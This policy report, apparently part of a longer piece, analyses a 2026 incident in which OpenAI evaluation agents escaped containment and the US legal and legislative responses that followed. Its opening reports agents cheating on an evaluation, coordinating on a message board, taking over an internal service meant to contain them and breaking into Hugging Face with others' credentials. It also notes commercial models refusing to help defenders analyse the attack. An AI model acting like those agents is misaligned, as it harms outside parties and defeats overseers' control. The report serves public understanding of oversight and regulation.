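Agents escaped again on 8 July. From 11 to 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied private code and data. Nobody had told them to attack the company, but they had inferred that it might hold material that would help them with the evaluation.

The AI safety organisations METR (2026) and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. According to Redwood's Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used a message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined the attack, which grew out of the cheating. METR took no payment from OpenAI. But the investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July and left out OpenAI's response, so the public still depends largely on OpenAI for information about what its staff knew and when.

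Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company had informed unnamed law enforcement agencies and did not know which model the attacker had used. OpenAI found the connection on 20 July, after a separate alarm on its own network. OpenAI (2026) announced it the next day.

### Which federal bodies responded

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they did | Order, request or own choice |
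|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Disclosed the breach | Own choice |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI | Stopped the evaluation, told Hugging Face, then told the public | Own choice |
| 23 July | White House | Said that its science adviser was monitoring the situation | No known order or request |
| 23 July | FBI, part of the Justice Department | Declined to comment | No charge or lawsuit announced by early December |
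| 23–25 July | OpenAI | Shut down the family of research models and stopped training the main one | Own choice |
| 26 August | OpenAI | Published its technical report | Own choice |
| 9 September | Senate subcommittee | Asked OpenAI for records by 1 October | Request |
| 14 October | FTC | Demanded documents on security incidents and other subjects | Legally enforceable demand |
| By mid-November | CAISI | Issued guidance on incidents in AI training and evaluation | Voluntary guidance |
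| By early December | CISA | No public action over the attack found | None found |

OpenAI itself stopped the agents. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the main research model and others derived from it. Four days later it found and shut down another version from the same family. Officials may have privately encouraged these steps. A spokesperson quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but did not mention any instructions from them.

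The White House said publicly only that Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring events, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). Combs (2026) reported the same day, in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, that the FBI had declined to comment, which leaves open whether it was investigating. Hugging Face's report to law enforcement could have started a criminal inquiry that remains secret.

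CAISI could have examined the research model with OpenAI's consent, but it has published nothing about doing so. Hindustan Times reported that administration officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing model assessments while departments carried out Executive Order 14409. CAISI still published assessments of Chinese models in July, so the instruction does not fully explain why it has published nothing about the research model.

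Geller (2026) pointed out in November, in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the White House had left CISA out of the Super Intelligence Force. CISA is the federal agency that companies would normally contact about a cyberattack, and experts told Geller that the group might have difficulty working with the operators of critical infrastructure without it.

On 14 July, the day after the attack ended, the White House announced the clearinghouse for software flaws that the order had required. According to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026), it is called Gold Eagle, and the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security run it jointly. It gave the government a new channel for one part of the problem, the previously unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents had exploited in another company's software. OpenAI reported those flaws directly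 to that company, and no public account mentions any involvement by Gold Eagle.

When Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. Hugging Face staff used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. The early access for defenders planned under Executive Order 14409 would not have solved this problem if the models still refused to examine attack code.

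#### Questions from Congress

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI the September request. He asked for internal communications, technical information and the reasoning behind its leaders' decisions, according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). He also complained that OpenAI had given the outside investigators too little information. *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* (Clough, 2026) dates the letters to 9 September.

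OpenAI can decline a senator's request. A subpoena would be harder to refuse, but news reports do not mention one. It is also unclear from those reports whether OpenAI supplied the records by the deadline. If it did, the subcommittee could publish them or draft a law, but it could not order OpenAI to change its test environment.

Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the Trump administration to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Two representatives had proposed the AI Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's disclosure, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's office website.

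#### Action by the states

State officials used their existing consumer laws more forcefully. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August to find out whether its safety controls had broken state law (Kanchwala, 2026, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in November. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a defective environment and misled the public about it (TRT Haber, *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*).

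Bonta also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 public (SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026)). No court has tested these figures. If they are right, state investigators asked for and obtained information that OpenAI had left out of its voluntary disclosures.

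### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking, and it protects almost any computer connected to the internet. The Act makes it a crime to intentionally enter such a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The maximum sentence is usually a year in prison, or five years if, for example, the hacker acted for commercial gain. Intentionally damaging a computer by sending it code or commands can bring up to ten years. The Act also punishes reckless or accidental damage, but only if the person entered the computer intentionally.

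The agents used other people's login credentials, entered private systems and copied data. If an OpenAI engineer had done the same, prosecutors would have had a strong case. But a software agent is not a legal person, so prosecutors cannot charge it. They would have to prove that a human had the necessary intent, and a company is generally guilty only through the people who act for it.

The doctrine of transferred intent would not help much to show that OpenAI's staff had unlawful intent toward Hugging Face. For some crimes, the law transfers a person's intent from the planned victim to the actual one, so someone who tries to kill one man and kills another instead is still guilty of murder. OpenAI's staff meant the agents to hack practice targets that the company was entitled to use, so there was no unlawful intent to transfer.

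#### The Morris worm

An early case under the Act involved a program that caused damage its author did not intend. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program, or worm, that disabled thousands of computers. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld his conviction because the Act required prosecutors to prove that he intended the unauthorised access, but not the damage.

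Morris wrote his worm to enter computers he had no permission to use, whereas OpenAI had tried, inadequately, to keep its agents away from such computers. Under the ruling, a developer that sent agents into a stranger's network could not defend itself by claiming to have meant no harm. The ruling would not settle a case in which the developer never meant its agents to enter the network.

#### What the warnings could prove

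Prosecutors might argue that the earlier incidents made the attack foreseeable. In May, an agent had used a stranger's exposed login to search Hugging Face for a file. Criminal law often treats people as intending a result when they are practically certain it will follow. However, OpenAI's staff had made repairs before restarting the evaluations, and probably believed the repairs would work. They may have been careless or even reckless, but neither is enough under the Act if the access itself was unintentional.

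Which employees knew what would also matter. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise in early July how significant the agents' communication was. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed jurors to establish the bank's knowledge by adding together what different employees knew. Prosecutors would find it much harder to prove an intention to hack Hugging Face by combining several people's partial knowledge of a risk. The internal messages Hawley requested could show whether anyone understood the whole problem.

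Hugging Face could sue for damages under the same Act if it lost at least $5,000 in a year, but it would face the same difficulty over intent. A negligence claim under state law would be easier because it does not require intent. In a separate private lawsuit, the plaintiff argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" and asks a court to prevent further hacking. OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

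In Executive Order 14409, Trump instructed the Attorney General on AI-enabled computer crime. A president can tell prosecutors which cases to prioritize but cannot remove the intent requirement from a statute. Such instructions are therefore more useful against a criminal who deliberately uses a model to rob a bank than against a developer whose agents attack a bank without being told to.

The Act has good reason to require intent, since without that requirement a programmer whose faulty software contacted the wrong server could face a criminal charge. But a company that runs hundreds of hacking agents with reduced safeguards creates a much greater danger, which it can foresee. Congress could make it a crime to run such agents recklessly without changing the rule for ordinary programmers. After July 2026, developers will also find it harder to claim that they didn't foresee the risk, although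 foreseeing a risk would still not amount to the intent that the current Act requires.

### Who must report a cyber incident

Federal law has many rules on reporting cyber incidents, but each covers only particular organisations. For example, banks must notify their regulators of a serious incident within 36 hours, and federal civilian agencies must report to CISA. The rules most relevant to OpenAI would probably not have required it to report the Hugging Face attack.

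| Duty | Whom it covers | Deadline | Effect on OpenAI in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC disclosure rule | Public companies | Four business days after deciding that an incident is material | None; its shares were not publicly traded |
| Defence contract clause | Contractors with covered defence information | 72 hours | Probably none, unless the incident affected that information or the systems holding it |
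| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 | Mainly larger organisations in 16 sectors | 72 hours | None; the final rule was unfinished |

The 2022 act is the broadest of these and could cover about 316,000 organisations, according to an estimate in Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). Companies do not have to report under it until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and sent a final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The White House was still reviewing it on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), and there were no reports by early December that it had been published. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

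OpenAI would probably count as a covered organisation under the proposed rule, because information technology is one of the 16 sectors and the company is far too large to qualify as a small business. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have had to report the attack. The rule requires companies to report substantial incidents that they experience, so it would apply to Hugging Face as the victim if Hugging Face were large enough. It would not require OpenAI to report that its own agents had attacked someone else.

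OpenAI also had an incident on its own network. If the agents' takeover of its internal service, discovered on 5 July, had been substantial enough to require a report, that report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the Hugging Face attack began. OpenAI might have argued that the takeover was a limited problem in a research system, or that its own test had caused it. If CISA had received a report, it could have offered advice and asked questions, but it could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the evaluations. The act also restricts the government's use of a company's report in enforcement action against that company.

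OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it traced the attack and the public the next day, well within 72 hours. Another developer might have kept quiet, particularly if the victim had not already announced a breach. According to Axios, the August framework for pre-release review contains no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before their release, and state laws did not cover what happened at Hugging Face. California's law, for example, counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. It also requires developers to report cases in which a model deceives them to escape their controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

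Federal rules require organisations that hold dangerous pathogens such as anthrax to report any loss or release immediately, even if nobody outside has noticed. A similar duty for AI developers would have to define a reportable escape carefully. Agents often try things that their instructions do not allow, and reporting every blocked attempt could make the few important reports hard to find. The duty could instead apply whenever an agent reached an outside system without permission or took control of the system meant to contain it. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had an incident to report in May.

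### Testing before a model is ready for release

OpenAI never planned to release the research prototype, so it would have had no reason to submit the model for review under Executive Order 14409. The harm occurred while the company was running the kind of hacking evaluation that officials want developers to run before a release.

Officials had, however, closely examined GPT-5.6, the other model involved, before its general release on 9 July. Two days later, agents running the model with reduced safeguards were taking part in the attack. OpenAI says that the protections on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. If so, officials could have tested the public version accurately and still learned little about the danger inside OpenAI.

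Reviewing every internal model would be difficult because a developer may train many experimental versions and change them daily. A 30-day review of each would nearly halt research. The government could inspect the test environment instead. Before any highly capable model ran there, inspectors would check whether agents could reach the internet, whether alarms worked and who had the authority to stop a test. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens already have to register and accept inspections, even if they never sell a product.

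Developers could object that inspectors would see valuable research, and that a single software change can make a secure environment insecure. Companies would therefore need to monitor their environments continuously, in addition to being inspected regularly. OpenAI's staff investigated an alarm two weeks before the attack and let the evaluation continue, which suggests that detection alone is not enough. A rule requiring them to stop after such an alarm might have helped more than another test of the model.

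## Bills that would tie test results to binding orders

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several bills that would let a federal official stop a dangerous frontier model, but neither chamber had passed any of them. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft they released in June.

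Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft was split into separate bills because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Eleven bills containing most of the package passed the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

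The table compares it with three other bills that members have introduced. The oldest is the AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), from 2025.

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | American AI Security Act | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | "Covered foundation models", under Commerce Department rules | Training cost over $100 million; revenue of at least $500 million the year before | Trained with more than 10^26 operations |
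| Who tests? | Developers; licensed private verifiers assess the largest | NSA | No government tester; companies report incidents | Energy Department |
| Who decides? | Commerce Secretary | NSA | Department of Homeland Security | Energy Department runs the programme; Congress decides on later rules |
| What can be ordered? | A halt or limits on development, release or internal use | Changes before release | A slowdown or shutdown | Participation in testing before release |
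| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaking an emergency order | None reported | Up to $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an emergency order | At least $1 million a day |
| Deadlines | 72 hours to report an incident or refer an imminent risk | 30 days for review, plus a possible 30 | 15 days to report an incident | Programme starts within 90 days and ends after seven years |
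| State law | Blocks state duties in three areas; the November revision would keep stricter ones | None reported | None reported; its sponsor opposes a federal ceiling | None reported |

Two further proposals would put the government in charge of testing. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a SAFE Act in November, according to Lau and colleagues. It would reportedly let government testers block a release. The MONITOR Act would reportedly require approval before release. Senator Mark Warner had already used the name SAFE AI Act in July for a testing process led by NIST, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

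To see how the designs differ, suppose Congress enacts one of them in July 2027. In March 2028, a test shows that a new model, Model Y, can shut down a regional electricity grid without human help. Its developer, one of the largest, wants to release it that spring.

### Private verification under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act places duties on three groups of developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on the model at release and tell the government about serious incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. A developer above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must hire an "independent verification organisation",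 a federally licensed private assessor that can see the company's unredacted records at any time.

The verifier checks whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as the model helping with a weapon or escaping the developer's control. This standard is broader than a pass mark on a hacking test and much harder to apply consistently, because two verifiers could agree on everything Model Y can do but disagree about whether its value to medicine outweighs the danger to the grid.

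Suppose the verifier concludes on 1 March that Model Y poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The verifier must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on 5 March, which would expire on 19 April. A final order could then last until 18 July, and extending it would require a new finding. In the meantime, the developer could be barred even from using Model Y inside the company.

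The developer would have better legal protection than Anthropic had in June 2026. It could ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to the federal courts in Washington. The bill would also bar any other federal official from restricting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not prevent another order like the one against Claude Fable 5, since officials could cite concerns about foreign access instead.

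#### Where the referral could fail

The verifier has to decide that the risk is imminent, which the bill defines as "present or impending". The developer could argue that nobody is about to attack a grid while Model Y is still in a laboratory, and that filters will prevent such attacks after release. A verifier that wants to keep its client has some reason to accept this argument. The threat of losing its federal licence gives it a reason to reject the argument, but how strong a reason depends on rules that the Commerce Department has yet to write.

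The Secretary may do nothing even after a referral. The Canary Institute's *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a close reading of the bill, also points out that only about five companies would have a verifier with a duty to refer. A developer with $4 billion in revenue could build an equally dangerous model, and the Secretary could restrict it, but no private assessor would have to refer it.

The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules, license verifiers and receive reports. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official without Senate confirmation or a fixed term. The Canary Institute found that the bill gives the office no money and no power to subpoena documents. It also regrets that the bill dropped the June draft's protection for whistleblowers. Without that protection, an engineer who reported Model Y to the government through the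 bill's own reporting channel could be fired for it.

Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November. The revision would expand incident reporting, leave stricter state laws in force, and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

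Anthropic has circulated a bill with a similar structure but a weaker emergency power, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Private evaluators would report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but the department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model. Requiring a judge's approval would make a politically motivated suspension harder, but in a real emergency the judge would need to understand the evidence quickly. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

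### Government review before release

The American AI Security Act would replace the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 with a mandatory one. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to supply their own safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would check whether the model has serious cyber capabilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

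If the NSA received Model Y on 1 March, it would have until 31 March, or 30 April with an extension. It might recommend that the developer train the model to refuse requests to attack industrial control systems and prove that the refusals work. The developer would generally have to carry out the recommendations before release. This ties a test to a consequence much more directly than the FRONTIER Act does, because no one has to persuade a second official that the danger is imminent.

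But the developer may release the model if the government doesn't finish the review on time. If the NSA's testers found the grid attack on 20 April and their superiors were still arguing about the remedy on 1 May, Model Y could go on sale. It could also go on sale if the team had been too busy to start the review.

American merger law has a similar default. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, after which they can complete the deal unless officials ask for more information or go to court. Medicines have the opposite default, so a manufacturer still cannot sell a drug if the FDA misses its target date for a decision. The merger rule protects companies from slow officials. Officials can still sue to undo a merger later, but reversing a model's release is harder, particularly if the developer has published the weights.

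The MONITOR Act is described as a strict approval rule, under which Model Y would stay off the market until an official approved it. An overworked regulator would then cause delays instead of unsafe releases. Congress would have to choose which of these risks to accept. The FDA's default seems better for a model whose own developer has reported a severe danger, while the merger default does less harm for a routine update the agency hasn't reached. A law could use both by allowing release without approval at the deadline only if no tester had recorded a serious finding.

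#### Testing as a condition of release

The AI Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before release and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers could not release a model without meeting these requirements, but the bill sets no passing score.

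The Energy Department could therefore find that Model Y can shut down a grid but, if the developer had cooperated, have no power under the bill to block the model. The result would feed into a plan for permanent regulation that the department must send to Congress within 360 days of enactment. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* adds that the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill would secure the access to models that CAISI now has only by agreement, but leave the consequences of a bad test result to be decided later.

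#### Testers who can block a release

The SAFE outline would reportedly let government testers block a model's release, a power the Energy Department lacks. The testers who found the grid attack could block Model Y without having to persuade the Commerce Secretary. This would remove a step at which a finding can get lost, but it would also give developers a reason to be less candid with their testers.

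Most of the SAFE duties would reportedly begin about 18 months after enactment. A law passed in July 2027 would mostly take effect around January 2029, ten months too late for Model Y. The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write its main rules, so verifiers could in principle start work by early 2028. But a new testing office needs time to hire people and build secure facilities, and a rushed rule is easier to challenge in court. Congress could still make some duties start sooner. Developers already keep their own test results, and could start sending them to the government long before it was ready to repeat the tests.

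### Orders after an incident

Model Y's test would not trigger any action under the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to slow or stop their systems and report certain incidents within 15 days. Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials.

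Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives two reasons the bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. A reportable incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents escaped during a structured hacking test. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and OpenAI kept its research prototype internal.

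The exclusion spares the department many minor reports. Congress could limit the exclusion to what happens inside the test environment and keep that benefit.

The revenue condition creates another gap. According to Broadband Breakfast, the company must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A new model has no revenue from the previous year, so unless the final rules counted it together with its predecessors, Model Y might be exempt during its first months on the market, when people know least about what it can do.

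The FRONTIER Act would have covered more of the Hugging Face case. It applies to internal use and counts "loss of control" as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. The Canary Institute reads that term to include any escape from a test environment, though it wants the definition to say so explicitly. OpenAI would probably have had to file a report in May, when agents first reached the internet. An emergency order would have been much less likely, since nothing at that point suggested 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

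### The argument over licensing

A licensing regime for frontier models would require developers to show that a release is safe. Supporters think developers should bear this burden because they know their models best. Gottheimer argues that the government has to run the tests itself because private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances. A statutory licence with a deadline and a right of appeal could also be fairer to developers than the informal pressure of June 2026.

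Opponents worry about delay and political favouritism. A month's wait keeps a model from criminals, but also from people who would use it to find and repair software flaws. An official who must sign every release can also delay one because the company has annoyed the President. Deadlines and appeals reduce this danger, but a developer whose competitors are releasing new models every few months may give in long before an appeal is over.

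President Trump rejects all binding limits. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in September he called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. It is reasonable to be suspicious of companies that ask to be regulated, because large firms can often bear costs that would ruin a small competitor. That concern applies less to the FRONTIER Act, because its heaviest duties fall on about five of the richest developers.

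The Constitution may also limit the choice of design. If releasing a model counts as speech, which no court has settled, a licence requirement would be a prior restraint, a ban imposed before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films before cinemas could show them. It held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to block a film, and bear the burden of proof there. Anthropic's proposal to make the Commerce Department ask a judge fits those requirements best. The FRONTIER Act's short orders and expedited hearings come fairly close, and an approval rule with no deadline would be the most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge.

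Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further than licensing individual models. Their bill would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. The pause would cover internal training, which a release licence does not, and would apply even to models that had passed every test.

### Whether the regulator could do the work

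*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) argues that the power to test models under OpenAI's proposed federal framework would mean little without staff to do the testing. If CAISI must test a model by a deadline and the developer may release it once the deadline passes, the testing requirement works only when CAISI has enough staff to finish in time.

The same arithmetic applies to the American AI Security Act. Suppose developers submit 24 new or substantially modified models in a year, and the NSA has one team that needs 30 days to review each. The team could review about 12, and the other 12 could reach the market untested. Extensions would lengthen the queue. The NSA has more money than CAISI and already employs cleared specialists, but it would have to take them away from spying and network defence.

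The Great American AI Act draft would have given CAISI a statutory basis and authorised $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress would have had to appropriate that money separately. The draft would still have limited CAISI to evaluations and voluntary guidance. A Senate bill (S. 3952), sponsored by Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and co-sponsored by Maria Cantwell of Washington, would also write CAISI into law and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards. Either measure would stop a Commerce Secretary from abolishing CAISI but would not give it the power to issue binding orders.

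Private verification moves most of the cost to developers, but few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and several of them already work for the companies they would have to judge. Only about five developers would have to hire a verifier, so a verifier that lost one client could lose a fifth of the market. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office report each year on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry, but this would alert Congress to a problem only after it had developed.

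### State laws and the December 2025 order

Preemption of state law has caused more trouble for these bills than the design of the tests. The June draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its preemption would make the draft, as written, do more harm than good.

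The FRONTIER Act as introduced is narrower but has no expiry date for this provision. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. The sponsor's summary lists California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB-315 as targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and enforce general laws such as those on fraud.

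Trahan's revision would make the federal requirements a minimum that states could exceed. If California required developers to report an escape within 24 hours, the original bill would replace that deadline with the federal one of 72 hours. Under the revision, California could keep its shorter deadline, and a developer would have to meet both.

Industry wants a single rulebook for AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the association's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that figure is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and it depends on the association's assumptions. The bill count is also a weak guide to how states regulate frontier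 developers, since many state AI laws deal with subjects such as deepfakes or hiring software. The FRONTIER summary lists three state statutes on catastrophic risk.

Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the June draft's preemption a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). He argued that states have protected the public from technology companies while Congress stalled. One supporter of the FRONTIER Act, quoted by Capitol Releases, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. The bill also has no clause tying its ban on state duties to its own transparency duties. If a court struck down the transparency duties, the ban might remain, and developers would answer to neither the states nor the federal government.

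#### What the executive order can do

Trump has tried to restrain the states without Congress. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which gave instructions to several agencies:

- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to identify state laws that it considered "onerous" and withhold certain federal broadband funds from states that had them.
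- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models.
- The FTC was to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that alter a model's truthful answers, which led to its July 2026 proposal on accuracy.

The order also asked presidential advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws. The order could not displace state laws by itself. The Justice Department has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute, and Congress has passed no frontier AI statute that a state law could conflict with. Withholding federal money may work faster, though a state can sue if Congress did not authorise the funding condition. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, expects that preemption will need a bipartisan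 bargain even with all three federal branches involved.

### The votes in Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. From January they will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. They will be able to pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic caucus.

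Four votes look obtainable. Hawley has already sponsored legislation to make testing compulsory. According to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, has worked with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill about catastrophic risk. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, which would legally require them to take reasonable precautions, and to let the federal government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws.

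A veto is the larger obstacle. Overriding one takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to defy Trump openly. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that favours strict AI rules, thinks this would be hard without another shocking incident, and that a bill mild enough to attract those votes might achieve little.

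Congress could instead attach narrower provisions to bills that a president is reluctant to veto, such as the annual defence bill. 80,000 Hours considers CAISI funding the most obvious candidate, and sees signs of wide support for incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches. Lieu, who becomes chairman of the House Democratic caucus in January, wants to pass his kill-switch bill before then. In September the outgoing Speaker, Mike Johnson, said Congress could not rush AI legislation.

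Sen. Maria Cantwell may again chair the Senate Commerce Committee. Her October framework would have NIST set standards for frontier models, and have government and outside groups test the models continuously, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The framework left enforcement for later negotiation, though an aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties.

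Bills that have not become law by 3 January 2027 expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors will first have to settle the dispute over state law. Trahan's floor would make the bill easier for Democrats to support, but it removes the uniform national rule that Republicans and the industry wanted in return for accepting federal oversight. Without Obernolte, she could probably still get the bill through the House. She would have a harder time finding enough Republican senators to pass it, and an even harder time finding enough to override a veto.
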